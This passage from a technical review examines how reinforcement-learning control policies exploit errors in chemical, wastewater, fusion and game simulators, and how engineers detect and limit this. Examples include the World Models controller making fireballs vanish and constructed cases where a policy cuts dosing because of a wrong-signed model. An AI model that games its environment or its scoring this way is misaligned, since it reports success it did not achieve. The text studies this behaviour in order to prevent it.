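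There is much less evidence of this in chemical process simulators. Zhang and colleagues write that RL algorithms "tend to exploit the simulators" in SMPL, but their main text describes no particular exploit. Midgley reports no exploits either. His two mixtures consisted of similar hydrocarbons, for which property models are usually reliable, and he copied the simulator settings from published example files.

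van Kalmthout, Midgley and Franke (2022), in *Synthesis of separation processes with reinforcement learning*, connected an RL agent to the commercial simulator Aspen Plus and had it design distillation sequences for a hydrocarbon mixture. Aspen Plus failed to converge in only 0.01% to 0.03% of runs, but it converged with warnings in 24% of runs in one experiment and 35% in another. Their penalties cover failed flowsheets (10 million euros) and nonsensical results such as a condenser that adds heat (5 million), but not warnings. These sums are small beside the 1,552 million euros of annual revenue from one of their conventionally optimized designs. If an artifact had brought a valuable stream up to the required purity, a penalty of 5 million would hardly have discouraged the agent. There is no sign that this happened, however: the agent's best design earned 1,311 million euros a year, less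 than the 1,445 million of the best conventional design in the same simulator.

Comparison with MPC offers a similar check for control. *PC-Gym* (Bloor, Torraca and colleagues, 2024), another set of simulated processes, compares each RL policy with an MPC controller that is given the exact equations and future disturbances. The controller solves those equations with its own high-accuracy numerical scheme, so a policy that clearly beat it would be suspect. On the stirred-tank reactor, the MPC controller scored higher than all three RL algorithms. The test was mild because the policies could only move the cooling-water temperature between 295 K and 302 K.

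### Fixing the solver and checking its output

Engineers can prevent many integration errors with an adaptive solver, which estimates the error of each step and repeats the step at a shorter length if the estimate exceeds a set tolerance. For stiff equations, implicit methods are the usual choice because they use the rate at the end of the step and remain stable over long steps. However, a stable method can still produce negative amounts. Bonaventura and Della Rocca (2015), in *Monotonicity, positivity and strong stability of the TR-BDF2 method*, explain that implicit Euler, a first-order method, can keep amounts non-negative at every step size, but no Runge-Kutta method of higher order can. TR-BDF2, a second-order implicit method, produces negative A in the tank once kh exceeds about 2.4. Bonaventura and Della Rocca therefore use TR-BDF2 by default and repeat a step with implicit Euler whenever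 the result breaks a bound.

Implicit Euler gives 0.6 mol of B in the tank, below the true 0.78, so it creates no false reward for making B. If the reward penalized B as an unwanted by-product, the same error would make hot operation look better than it is.

A material balance at each step compares the net flow into the tank with the change in its contents. A reacting mixture needs a balance for each chemical element, because reactions turn one substance into another. The balance detects the error in the clipped tank, whose total is 1.5 mol, but not in the unclipped one, whose total is 1 mol despite the negative amount of A. The code therefore has to test for negative amounts before it clips them. In a one-dimensional transport model, *Conservative Discrete Structure Stabilizes Autoregressive Rollouts* (2026) limits the outflow from each cell before the update so that the cell can't lose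 more than it holds. It also records any mass that a last-resort clamp still adds.

When a check fails, the code can redo the step instead of penalizing the policy. *ReLaTS* (2026) describes an RL agent that chooses time steps for simulations of bodies moving under each other's gravity. If the energy error jumps, the program retries with a shorter time step, up to four times, which prevented the jumps.

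A result can pass both checks and still be inaccurate. Clipping A to zero and scaling B back to the original total gives 1 mol of B, which is possible but 28% too high. Nurkhametova and colleagues developed a more careful correction of this type for implicit solvers. It kept amounts non-negative and totals constant on several stiff reaction systems with little loss of accuracy. With explicit solvers, it reduced accuracy to first order.

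Solver failures should be treated differently from plant failures. A simulated reactor that overheats and trips should receive the penalty for a trip. If the solver merely fails to converge, the code can first retry with a shorter step or a better starting guess. If that fails too, a neutral option is to end the rollout and credit the policy with the learner's estimate of the return from the last valid state, though that estimate may be too high. The SMPL rule protects better against policies that learn to crash the solver, but it also drives them away from profitable conditions that are difficult only for the solver. Discarding failed runs altogether makes a policy that fails mostly in hard conditions look better than it is, so engineers should report the failure rate next to the return.

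The most direct test of a finished policy is to replay it from the same starting states, with the same disturbances, at a tolerance ten times finer. In the tank, the yield of B falls from 1.5 to 0.80 mol with ten shorter Euler steps and to 0.78 mol with a hundred. Replaying both the policy and its recorded actions separates the solver's error from the policy's reaction to it. The test takes much less time than training. The main experiment of van Kalmthout and colleagues took about 194 hours for 10,151 episodes, or 69 seconds each, so replaying the best hundred designs at the same speed would take about two hours.

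Tighter solver tolerances do not correct property errors, so the ethanol column modelled as an ideal mixture reaches 99% purity at any tolerance. Engineers can catch these errors by replaying the policy with a second property model fitted to measured vapour-liquid data for the same mixture, and by comparing every product purity with the known azeotropes.

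## What goes wrong when the training simulator is learned from data?

When nobody has a good physical model of a plant, engineers can fit a neural network to the plant's operating records and use it as the simulator for training a policy. No physical equations keep the network's predictions plausible where the records contain little data. Its errors also build up when it uses each prediction as input for the next. The records may not show what the control actions do, because the plant's existing controller chose those actions in response to the plant's condition.

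### From predicting one step to simulating a day

A learned dynamics model takes a window of recent measurements and actions and predicts the next measurement. Training reduces the average squared difference between its predictions and the recorded values. The inputs during training are all recorded data, so the model never predicts from its own earlier outputs.

To turn the model into a simulator, a program adds each prediction to the window, drops the oldest entry, inserts the policy's next action and repeats. After 240 steps, a 240-step window contains no real measurements of the predicted quantity, and every earlier error is part of the input. The bound by Asadi and colleagues limits the growth of these errors only if the one-step error stays below a fixed size everywhere, which a test on the records can't establish. Once accumulated errors push the simulated state out of the recorded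 range, the model extrapolates, its errors grow, and the state moves further from that range. This can happen even if the simulation repeats the recorded actions. A policy in training makes it worse by choosing actions that the operators rarely took.

High one-step accuracy is also easy to achieve on a slow process. Suppose phosphate readings in wastewater have a standard deviation of 0.3 mg/L, and an extra chemical dose lowers phosphate by 0.005 mg/L in each two-minute step. A model that ignored the dose but was otherwise exact would still explain more than 99.9% of the variation one step ahead. But over eight hours of extra dosing, the missing effect could add up to 1.2 mg/L.

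### A policy that cheated a learned game

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes the best-known early demonstration of a policy exploiting a learned simulator. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play in a video game where monsters throw fireballs across a room and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. One network compressed each frame into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside the learned game and tested it in the real one.

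In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that kept the monsters from ever firing during some episodes. It could also make a fireball vanish as it began to form by moving in certain ways. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually reaches states far from the training data, where the model is wrong. Their controller also received the model's hidden state, the internal memory from which the model generates the game. This made it easier to find movements that manipulated that memory.

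Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the learned game more random. The model predicts a probability distribution for the next frame, and a temperature setting controls how widely the program samples from it. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and ran each one 100 times in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
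| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The controllers with nearly perfect scores in the learned game did slightly worse in the real game than random play, which scored 210. At a temperature of 0.10, the model almost always chose its most likely prediction, and the monsters never fired whatever the controller did. Almost any policy would have scored well there, so the low real score came more from the controller having nothing to learn than from an exploit. The vanishing fireballs are a better example of exploitation.

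Extra randomness makes a trick that depends on a precise response from the model less reliable, but too much makes the game too hard to learn. Ha and Schmidhuber tune the temperature, which sets the amount of randomness. The score in the learned game is no guide for this, since it was highest at the temperature with the worst result in the real game. They could compare temperatures by playing the real game hundreds of times, but an engineer tuning a plant simulator in the same way would need trials on the plant.

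### Phosphorus removal at a Danish wastewater plant

The same difficulty appeared with data from a real plant in a series of studies on the Kolding Central wastewater plant at Agtrup, Denmark. The plant removes phosphorus partly with bacteria and partly by adding metal salts, which bind phosphate into solids. *Deep Learning Based Simulators for the Phosphorus Removal Process Control* (Mohammadi, Stokholm-Bjerregaard and colleagues, 2024) fitted six models to 19 months of the plant's records to predict phosphate, ammonia, nitrate and the metal dose one step ahead. The models were a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries a memory from step to step; three variants of the transformer, which weighs all parts of the input window against each other; and two simple linear models.

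All six models exceeded 97% accuracy on test data. Mohammadi and colleagues then ran each one as a simulator from four starting points in different seasons, feeding in the doses the plant had actually used. The error fluctuated but was notably larger late in the runs. The LSTM and the linear models followed the process at first, but their predictions then flattened towards a constant. The transformer variants' predictions kept changing but reached the wrong values, and one variant produced swings larger than the real ones. No model was clearly best in all four periods.

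Either kind of failure could mislead a policy. For example, if simulated phosphate settles at the same level regardless of the dose, the policy will learn to cut the dose because a lower dose costs less.

Mohammadi, Ortiz-Arroyo and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Long Short-Term Memory-based Wastewater Treatment Simulators for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, fed the LSTM's predictions back as inputs during training, so that it learned to predict from its own imperfect outputs. They also replaced the squared error with a loss based on the shape and timing of the whole predicted curve. Over a year of simulations, these changes reduced the dynamic time warping error by up to 98% compared with the original LSTM. Dynamic time warping stretches one curve in time to match the other before comparing them, so it penalizes only lightly a peak that arrives early or late.

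*Multi-Step Simulation Improvement for Time Series Using Exogenous State Variables* (Mohammadi, Ortiz-Arroyo and colleagues) added temperature, wastewater flow and the plant's process phase as simulator inputs, using their recorded values at every step instead of predicting them. The mean squared error was 55% lower and the time-warping error 34% lower than in a model without these variables. The method assumes that dosing does not affect any of the added variables, which is reasonable for temperature and flow. The phosphate values in the simulator's input window were all predictions after the first 240 steps of a 720-step simulated day.

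In *Application of Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms in Optimizing Wastewater Treatment*, Mohammadi, Ortiz-Arroyo and colleagues (2024) trained policies in the improved simulator to set the doses of an iron salt and polyaluminium chloride. They used soft actor-critic, an RL algorithm that rewards a policy for keeping some randomness in its actions as well as for its return. The reward combined chemical costs, the Danish tax on discharged phosphorus and a penalty that grew steeply with phosphate concentration. The best policy was trained with random delays in its measurements and actions. Compared with the plant's existing controller, it cut phosphorus emissions by 36%, total costs by 9% and deviation from the phosphate target by 77%.

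All these gains are simulated, and none of the four studies reports running a policy on the plant. The same simulator was used for training and scoring, so exploiting a simulator error would have raised a policy's score. The existing controller was not available to run in the simulator, so Mohammadi and colleagues replayed the doses it had given on the plant, starting from the same state. The replayed doses could not adjust when simulated phosphate departed from the plant measurements.

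The cost figures, which appear to cover about one simulated day, show how much depends on the simulator's response to dosing.

| Cost (Danish kroner, rounded) | Recorded doses | Best RL policy |
|---|---|---|
| Iron salt | 149 | 807 |
| Polyaluminium chloride | 354 | 267 |
| Phosphorus tax | 2,421 | 1,579 |
| Total | 2,925 | 2,653 |

The paper says the policies used less chemical overall, but the best one spent more than twice as much on chemicals as the existing controller, including over five times as much on iron salt. Its total cost in simulation was lower because the extra chemicals cost 570 kroner and the simulator predicted they would reduce the tax by 843 kroner. If the same doses achieved less than about two-thirds of the predicted phosphorus reduction on the plant, the policy would cost more than the existing controller.

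### What records from a controlled plant can't show

It is hard to tell from the plant's records whether the simulator predicts the effect of dosing correctly, because a feedback controller chose the doses. Mohammadi and colleagues say the controller in their first study set the dose in proportion to the gap between measured phosphate and its setpoint. High doses therefore coincide with high phosphate in the records, and a model that learns this association can wrongly predict that dosing raises phosphate.

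A constructed example shows how badly this can go. Let y be the amount by which phosphate exceeds its setpoint, in mg/L, and u the dose above a base level. Apart from random disturbances, the plant follows

$$y_{t+1} = 0.9\,y_t - 0.2\,u_t$$

and the controller always sets u equal to y. In the records, y therefore shrinks to 0.7 of its value at each step. Any model of the form ây − b̂u fits those records equally well as long as â − b̂ = 0.7. The table gives the next value of y predicted by four such formulas when y is now 1 mg/L.

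| Formula for the next y | No extra dose (u = 0) | Recorded dose (u = 1) | Double dose (u = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant: 0.9y − 0.2u | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Dose has no effect: 0.7y | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Dose works twice as well: 1.1y − 0.4u | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Dose raises phosphate: 0.7u | 0 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

All four match at the recorded dose and differ at every other dose. Neither more data from the same controller nor a test on held-out records would distinguish them.

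Suppose the incoming wastewater also adds 0.1 mg/L at every step. Under the existing controller, y settles at 0.33 mg/L on the plant and in every model. A policy trained in the last model would stop the extra dosing, because in that model y would then settle at 0.1 mg/L with no chemical cost. On the plant, y would rise to 1 mg/L. The policy has exploited a model error that makes it look better than the existing controller when it is worse. The model in which the dose works twice as well leads to a different mistake, because a policy trained there would rely on each litre of chemical having more effect than it has on the plant. If the Agtrup simulator had an error of that kind, it could erase the 9% saving.

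Training on long rollouts can make this worse. When a simulator runs with recorded doses, those doses carry information about the phosphate that the plant's sensor measured. In the example, the formula 0.7u needs no simulated phosphate, because the recorded dose equals the measured phosphate. It therefore accumulates no error and has the smallest error over a long rollout of all the formulas that fit, so training for accuracy over many steps would select it even though its sign is wrong. The Danish simulators also ran on recorded doses, so some of their improvement over long rollouts could come from the information in those doses. Comparing the simulators with ordinary records can't show whether it did, because the doses in those records carry the same information.

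Real records are usually more informative than those in the example, because setpoints change, pumps reach their limits, and operators override the controller. These events vary the dose for reasons other than the current phosphate level. But they may be few, and an unmeasured cause can still mislead the model. If operators raise the dose because they know a factory is about to discharge phosphate, for example, the records will show high doses followed by high phosphate.

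The dependable remedy is to make small random changes to the dose during normal operation, although this uses some extra chemicals and somewhat worsens effluent quality. Ha and Schmidhuber's data already included random actions because it came from random play of their game. Their other remedy, raising the temperature, does not help here because it adds noise without correcting a model that has the wrong sign for the dose's effect. An ensemble can also fail, because models fitted to the same records can all have the same error.

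### A simulator meant only for screening plans

*Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic, 2026) limits the use of its simulator for this reason. The simulator, CCSS-RS, was built from two years of records at the Avedøre plant near Copenhagen. The records contain 906,815 time steps, taken 1 to 20 minutes apart, with 43% of the values missing. The model takes 512 steps of history, planned control settings and recorded values for outside influences such as inflow, and predicts ammonium, nitrate, nitrous oxide, oxygen and suspended solids.

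The model's error grows slowly for a learned simulator. The root-mean-square error over the five quantities was 0.50 for rollouts of 100 steps and 0.66 for rollouts of 1,000 steps, or about 33 hours. Simethy and colleagues also removed parts of the model and its training, and found two whose value short tests would have missed. Removing the part that feeds the planned controls into every step barely changed the error at 100 steps but raised it by 11% at 1,000. Removing a training penalty that makes one long prediction agree with two shorter ones joined together had a similar effect, raising the error by 12% at 1,000 steps.

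They then used the model to predict the effect of changing the plant's oxygen setpoint. In both periods they examined, raising the setpoint by 0.2 mg/L increased predicted ammonium by 0.5 to 1.4 mg/L, and lowering it by the same amount reduced predicted ammonium by 1.1 to 2.3 mg/L. Raising the setpoint would normally be expected to lower ammonium, because the bacteria that convert ammonium to nitrate need oxygen. Simethy and colleagues point out that the plant alternates between aerated and unaerated phases, which can change the balance between the biological processes. Feedback is another possible explanation. Avedøre adjusts its treatment based on measured ammonium, nitrate and oxygen, so high oxygen setpoints in the records may be a response to high ammonium. The predictions alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

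The effect carries over to the ranking of plans. Simethy and colleagues scored eight versions of a recorded control plan on predicted ammonium, predicted nitrous oxide, oxygen outside its target band and distance from the recorded plan. The version that lowered the oxygen setpoint by 0.1 mg/L ranked second, and the one that raised it by 0.1 mg/L ranked last. The top-ranked version smoothed out the setpoint's sudden changes. It also differed most from the recorded plan, so its predicted benefit probably has the least support in the data. Nitrous oxide made up a quarter of the score, although in a separate test the model's long-range predictions of it were no better than assuming it stayed constant.

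An RL agent trained on this simulator with a similar reward would probably learn to cut aeration, which also saves electricity. If the predicted sign is wrong, ammonium in the plant's discharge would rise.

Simethy and colleagues describe the model's responses as "learned associations, not causal guarantees" and propose it only for comparing a few plans offline, with an operator reviewing the result before anyone changes the plant. They have not tested its recommendations on the plant or claimed that it is suitable for designing controllers. A later system, described in *Explainable Wastewater Digital Twins* (2026), adds what its title calls self-falsifying decision support. Human review is a safeguard when there are eight plans, because an engineer can question a prediction that more oxygen means more ammonium, but RL training compares thousands of policies without anyone looking at the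 predictions behind each score.

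## Do models that combine physics with data leave less to exploit?

The wastewater simulators had to learn everything from plant records, including facts engineers already know, such as that chemical reactions don't create phosphorus atoms. A hybrid model uses equations for the known physics and fits only the uncertain parts to data. This rules out some model errors, so a policy can't exploit them. Other errors remain, and they can be harder to notice because the predictions look physically sensible.

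### Three ways to add physics

One design keeps the physical balances for material and energy and uses a neural network only for terms that are hard to derive, usually the reaction rates. Another runs a complete physical model and adds a learned correction for the gap between its predictions and the measurements. *Neural ODEs for Chemical Reactor Modeling*, a newsletter article, recommends the second design because the gap is usually smoother and simpler than the full dynamics, but this is true only if the physical model is already close to the real plant. In the third design, called a physics-informed neural network, a network predicts everything, and its training loss includes a penalty for breaking physical equations.

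*Hybrid model for CSTR*, a course text on stirred-tank reactors, lists lower data requirements and better extrapolation among the advantages of hybrid models over purely data-driven ones. When a policy trains on a hybrid model, it also matters which errors the model's design makes impossible.

### Conservation by construction

Consider a stirred tank of constant volume. Let c be the list of concentrations in the tank, c_in the concentrations in the feed, and τ the average time that material spends in the tank. Then

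$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{c_{in} - c}{\tau} + N\,r(x)$$

Here r(x) is the vector of reaction rates, which a network predicts from the state x. The stoichiometric matrix N has a row for each substance and a column for each reaction. Each entry is the number of molecules of the substance that the reaction makes, or minus the number it uses up.

Now let E be a matrix that gives the number of atoms of each element in each substance. A balanced reaction has the same atoms on both sides, so EN = 0. Multiplying the equation by E gives

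$$\frac{d(Ec)}{dt} = \frac{Ec_{in} - Ec}{\tau} + EN\,r(x) = \frac{Ec_{in} - Ec}{\tau}$$

The learned rates have dropped out. Whatever the network predicts, atoms enter the tank only with the feed and leave only with the outflow.

*Embedding Linear Equality Constraints in Probabilistic Neural Networks for Dynamic Modelling* (2026) uses a closed reactor with two reversible reactions, A + B ⇌ C and A + C ⇌ D. The first turns one B into one C and the second turns one C into one D, so B + C + D stays constant. A − B + D also stays constant, because the first reaction uses one A and one B, and the second uses one A and makes one D. The paper builds both quantities into its network as constraints.

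Standard solvers preserve such totals apart from rounding, but clipping negative amounts to zero changes them, as in the tank that made product from nothing. The balances also allow negative amounts. If the network predicts that A keeps turning into B when no A is left, the amount of A becomes negative and B exceeds what the feed could supply. Engineers can prevent this by multiplying each learned rate by the concentrations of its reactants, so that the reaction stops when one runs out.

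The derivation assumes that the engineer knows which reactions occur. Yu, Su and colleagues (2026) avoid this assumption in *An Invariant Compiler for Neural ODEs in AI-Accelerated Scientific Simulation* by replacing N with a matrix whose columns span every change in composition that conserves the elements. They trained the resulting model on 1,000 trajectories from a simulated network of nitrogen oxide reactions with five substances and tested it on 200 new starting conditions.

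| Model | Error in element totals | Mean squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 6.8 × 10⁻³ | 9.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Network with penalty | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻² |
| Conservation built in | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |

Compared with the plain network, the penalty made the element totals about 60 times more accurate but the predictions about 12,000 times worse. Yu and colleagues used a single penalty weight for this comparison, so better tuning might have reduced the damage, but other studies report similar difficulties. For a reactor that makes ethylbenzene from benzene and ethylene, *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Linear Equality Constraints* (2024) found that a plain network broke the stoichiometry and that a penalty severely hindered training. On a distillation column, *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025)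 found that a penalized network still violated the material balances. A version that enforced the balances met them to within about 10⁻⁶, but its predictions were less accurate than an unconstrained network's.

A policy can still gain by exploiting a small average violation. Training the network reduces the violation averaged over sample points, but training the policy favors the states where the violation increases the reward most. The violation can also accumulate. If a model of a closed reactor gains 0.1% of its material at each step, the simulated reactor contains 27% too much material after 240 steps.

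### What a policy can still exploit

Element balances put a ceiling on how much product a model can promise, but the plant's best yield may be far below that ceiling. In the following constructed example, A turns into the product B, and B slowly turns into a waste product C. All three contain the same atoms. The steady-state yield of B is

$$\frac{k_1\tau}{(1+k_1\tau)(1+k_2\tau)}$$

where k₁ and k₂ are the rate constants of the two reactions. At 350 K, k₁τ is 1 and k₂τ is 0.1. Heating the tank to 370 K multiplies k₁ by 4 and k₂ by 16. The operators have never gone above 350 K, and the learned model has k₁ right but holds k₂ at its 350 K value beyond that point.

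| Temperature | Yield of B on the plant | Yield of B in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 350 K | 45% | 45% |
| 356 K | 49% | 55% |
| 370 K | 31% | 73% |

The plant runs best at about 356 K. A policy trained in the model would heat the tank to the highest temperature allowed and lose much of the product, even though the model conserves atoms.

A wrong reaction network causes a similar error. If the engineer leaves the reaction from B to C out of N and the plant measures only B, the model can still reproduce the 45% yield by making A react slightly more slowly. Heat then cannot destroy the product in the model. The approach of Yu and colleagues does not leave out reactions, but element balances alone allow a reaction to run past its chemical equilibrium.

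Energy needs separate treatment. If the learned rates also determine the heat released in the energy balance, the model can't predict product without the corresponding heat. If a network predicts the temperature separately, nothing ties it to the reaction rates, and a policy could gain by moving to conditions where the model underestimates the heat. Even when they are linked, the heat of reaction and the cooling capacity must be right. *Picard-KKT-hPINN* (2025) adds a method for enforcing the nonlinear energy balance in a surrogate for a methanol reactor, alongside four linear atom balances.

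A learned correction can hide a wrong parameter in the physical model. In the heated reactor example, the plant temperature is 300 + 10u, the limit is 350 K and the data stop at u = 3. If the physical model uses 300 + 9u, a network can learn the missing u from the data, making the sum exact up to u = 3. If the correction then levels off at 3 K, the hybrid model predicts 348 K at u = 5, where the plant is already at 350 K. Optimization would raise u to about 5.22, and the plant would reach 352.2 K. Fitting the coefficient to the data first would have given 10 and left nothing to correct. A large correction within the range of the data therefore suggests an error in the physical model.

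A model that obeys conservation laws can still respond in the wrong direction, which was the main worry with the wastewater simulators. *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) checks for this in a model of a building's temperature. Before training a policy, it tests the signs of the model's derivatives and looks for abnormal temperature responses to different control inputs. The resulting policy then ran in a real student office. This check requires knowing the correct sign, which is easy for a heater but harder for a treatment plant that alternates between aerated and unaerated phases.

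### Policies trained in hybrid models

In *A novel implicit hybrid machine learning model and its application for reinforcement learning*, Machalek, Quah and Powell trained an RL policy in a hybrid model of a stirred-tank reactor. Their implicit model has unknown values on both sides of its equations, so the program solves the physics and the network together by iteration. It had a lower modelling error than an explicit hybrid, which computes its output directly.

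The policy trained on the hybrid model beat real-time optimization, which repeatedly recalculates the best operating point, and did nearly as well as a policy trained on the reactor itself. Training on the reactor took over 60,000 interactions, while the hybrid model used 6,000 historical data points. The reactor was almost certainly simulated, since few plants could allow 60,000 trials. The small gap between the two policies suggests that errors in the hybrid model did little harm in this case. The study does not show how much the physics contributed, because both of the models it compared were hybrids.

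Nuclear fusion is a harder test. A tokamak holds hot plasma in a magnetic field, and a sudden loss of control, called a disruption, can damage the machine. In *Active Disruption Avoidance and Trajectory Design for Tokamak Ramp-downs*, Wang, So and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to reduce the plasma current of the planned SPARC tokamak from 8.7 million amperes to below 2 million while keeping eight quantities within limits.

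Wang and colleagues' training model combines energy and particle balances with an established formula for how fast the plasma loses heat. Its equations for the current and the internal inductance, which depends on how the current is spread across the plasma, come from earlier work. A neural network supplies only the rate of change of one voltage in these equations. They fitted the model to 336 of 481 ramp-downs simulated in RAPTOR, a more detailed plasma simulator, and varied seven uncertain physical parameters at random during training.

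They then ran the policy in RAPTOR. It crossed the limits much less than a simple fixed schedule with the same average rate of current reduction, but it slightly exceeded the inductance limit at the end. Two other quantities spiked when the plasma switched to a state that holds heat less well, and Wang and colleagues attribute these spikes to the simulator's numerics. The trajectories they generated with the policy under strict limits exceeded the inductance limit by a similarly small amount, so the inductance excess may reflect a trade-off in the reward more than an error in the hybrid model.

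A second experiment gives stronger evidence of model error. Wang and colleagues used the hybrid model to optimize a fixed schedule that does not respond to measurements. In the hybrid model, the schedule respected the limits about as well as the policy did. In RAPTOR, it exceeded the inductance limit significantly near the end, probably because the two simulators differ. The learned voltage directly drives the inductance equation, so the network is a plausible source of the error, though the experiment does not isolate its effect. The policy, which could react to measurements, largely avoided the violation.

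RAPTOR both generated the training data and served as the plant, so the test can't reveal errors in RAPTOR. Wang and colleagues call its relatively low fidelity the study's biggest limitation. A follow-up, *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* (2025), used a real tokamak. It fitted a similar hybrid model to 311 pulses, only five of them in the high-performance regime of interest, and used the model to design ramp-down trajectories. These significantly reduced the current and energy left when the plasma ended. One trajectory also worked at a plasma current 20% above the baseline, a small extrapolation. The experiments tested trajectories planned in advance, not an RL policy acting on live measurements.

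The correction can also apply to the simulator's states. Liang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *A novel sim2real reinforcement learning algorithm for process control*, add a "state adaptor" that aligns simulated states with real ones before the policy trains on them. Their method, SA-PPO, improved the mean squared error by 1.96% and a second score, R, by 21.64% on average. These results come from a simulated roasting process and reflect the whole method, which also changes how training estimates future rewards. An adaptor fitted to steady operation would have little information about the unusual states a new policy might reach.

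### Hybrid and purely data-driven training compared

The clearest evidence on profit comes from the vinyl acetate study by Dake and colleagues, which did not involve RL. Including known mass balances made the worst profit loss much smaller than with a neural network alone, but it was still large.

Mayfrank, Velioglu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Koopman eNMPC*, compared the two kinds of model as training environments for RL, using a simulated stirred-tank reactor as the plant. The controller had to cut cooling costs as electricity prices varied while keeping the reactor within its limits. They trained policies in two ensembles of ten networks, one with a physics penalty and one without. The physics covered the flows and the cooling but not the reaction rate. They tried both a neural-network policy and an MPC controller whose limits RL adjusted, and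 repeated each training run ten times.

With the MPC controller, the physics-informed ensemble gave better results than the plain one between 200 and 500 hourly steps of plant data, and the two performed about equally after that. With the neural-network policy, both ensembles needed similar amounts of data, but some policies trained without physics began to violate limits again late in training. The ensembles differed more in prediction than in control. In an example from one training run of each kind, nine of the ten physics-informed networks predicted a week of operation accurately after 500 steps, while the plain networks were about as inaccurate after 500 steps as the physics-informed ones were after 20 steps.

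One reason is that the penalty applied at 2,000 points spread over the whole permitted range of states and inputs, including areas with no plant data. But the penalty constrained the model only partly. Adding the reactor's two scaled equations cancels the reaction rate, so the physics determines how the sum of concentration and temperature changes, while the data alone must determine how fast the reaction converts one into the other. A policy could still exploit an error in that rate. Policy training used simulated runs of at most eight steps, which limited the effect of the plain networks' drift and may explain why the final scores were so close.

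Most other comparisons measure prediction error. *Machine learning-based hybrid dynamic modeling and economic predictive control of carbon capture* (2025) found that, for carbon capture on ships, a hybrid model trained on little data predicted several steps ahead satisfactorily, while two purely data-driven networks did not. The study used predictive control and did not train an RL policy. Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2022), in *Near-optimal Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Data for Zone Temperature Control*, trained RL agents in physically consistent building models and found that the agents performed close to the optimum. They computed that optimum in the same models, so the result shows that training worked well, but not whether the policies would be near-optimal in the building itself.

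None of these comparisons measured exploitation by checking each policy's predicted return against its return on the plant. *Dream-MPC* (2026) made that check, although its model is purely data-driven and its task is swinging up a simulated two-link pendulum. It compared the two returns for three training runs with ten test episodes each and found small differences, which it took as a sign that the policy may not be exploiting the model. A full test would also have to run other policies on the plant, because the model could still underestimate the return of a better policy that training rejected.

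## Can uncertainty estimates keep a policy where the model is reliable?

Physical equations rule out some errors, but the fitted part of a model can still be wrong wherever data are scarce. If engineers could estimate the possible error for each state and action, training could penalize the policy for going where the estimate is high. Engineers usually make this estimate with ensembles or Gaussian processes. Near the data, these methods tend to rank states and actions correctly by model error, but the estimated size of the error is often far off, and both methods can miss an error that every fitted model shares.

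### Ensembles and Gaussian processes

Both methods estimate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and not from random disturbances in the process.

To build an ensemble, an engineer fits several neural networks to the same data, starting each from different random weights and presenting the data in a different order. Where data are plentiful, every network has to fit them, so the predictions agree. Elsewhere the predictions depend on the starting weights and drift apart. For N networks with predictions f₁ to f_N and average f̄, the disagreement is

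$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}(f_k-\bar f)^2$$

A Gaussian process predicts the output at a new input from its similarity to the recorded inputs. A kernel function k(v, v′) sets how strongly the outputs at two inputs should correlate. Let K hold the kernel values between all pairs of recorded inputs, k∗ those between the recorded inputs and a new input v, y the recorded outputs, and σₙ² the variance of the measurement noise. The prediction at v then has mean and variance

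$$\mu = k_*^T(K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}y, \qquad \sigma^2 = k(v,v) - k_*^T(K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}k_*$$

The first term, k(v, v), is the variance before any data, and the second term is how much the data reduce it. A common kernel is s² exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between two inputs and ℓ is a length scale. With this kernel, after one noiseless measurement, the variance at distance d from it is s²(1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)). That is 22% of s² at half a length scale, 63% at one and 98% at two.

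The recorded outputs y affect the variance only through the fitted values of s, ℓ and σₙ, so the variance mainly measures distance from the data. It also levels off at s² far from the data, so the penalty there is nearly constant and small steps back towards the data barely reduce it.

### The heated reactor with a margin for uncertainty

In the heated reactor, the plant temperature is 300 + 10u, the limit is 350 K, and the model was fitted only to data up to u = 3. Suppose an engineer fits three models that are exact up to u = 3 and above it underestimate the true temperature by 0, 0.5 and 1 times (u−3)². Their average is the model from the original example, and the outer two differ from it by 0.5(u−3)². The engineer uses this difference as the uncertainty, multiplies it by k and adds the result to the average prediction before checking it against the limit.

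| Margin | Input u | Plant temperature (K) |
|---|---|---|
| None (k = 0) | 5.25 | 352.5 |
| k = 0.5 | 5.11 | 351.1 |
| k = 1 | 5.00 | 350 |
| k = 2 | 4.83 | 348.3 |
| Any k, if all three models share the error | 5.25 | 352.5 |

With k = 1 the margin equals the error, but only because one of the three models happens to match the plant. If the models subtracted 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 times (u−3)² instead, the uncertainty would be a fifth as large. The plant would then reach 351.9 K with k = 1, and holding it at 350 K would require k = 5. If all three models subtracted 0.5 times (u−3)², the uncertainty would be zero and no value of k would help. All of these ensembles fit the data up to u = 3 equally well.

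### ME-TRPO: training on randomly chosen models

The three algorithms that set the pattern for later work date from 2018 and 2020. Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, used an ensemble without any penalty. Their algorithm, ME-TRPO, repeats five steps:

1. Run the current policy in the real environment, usually for 3,000 time steps, and add the results to the data.
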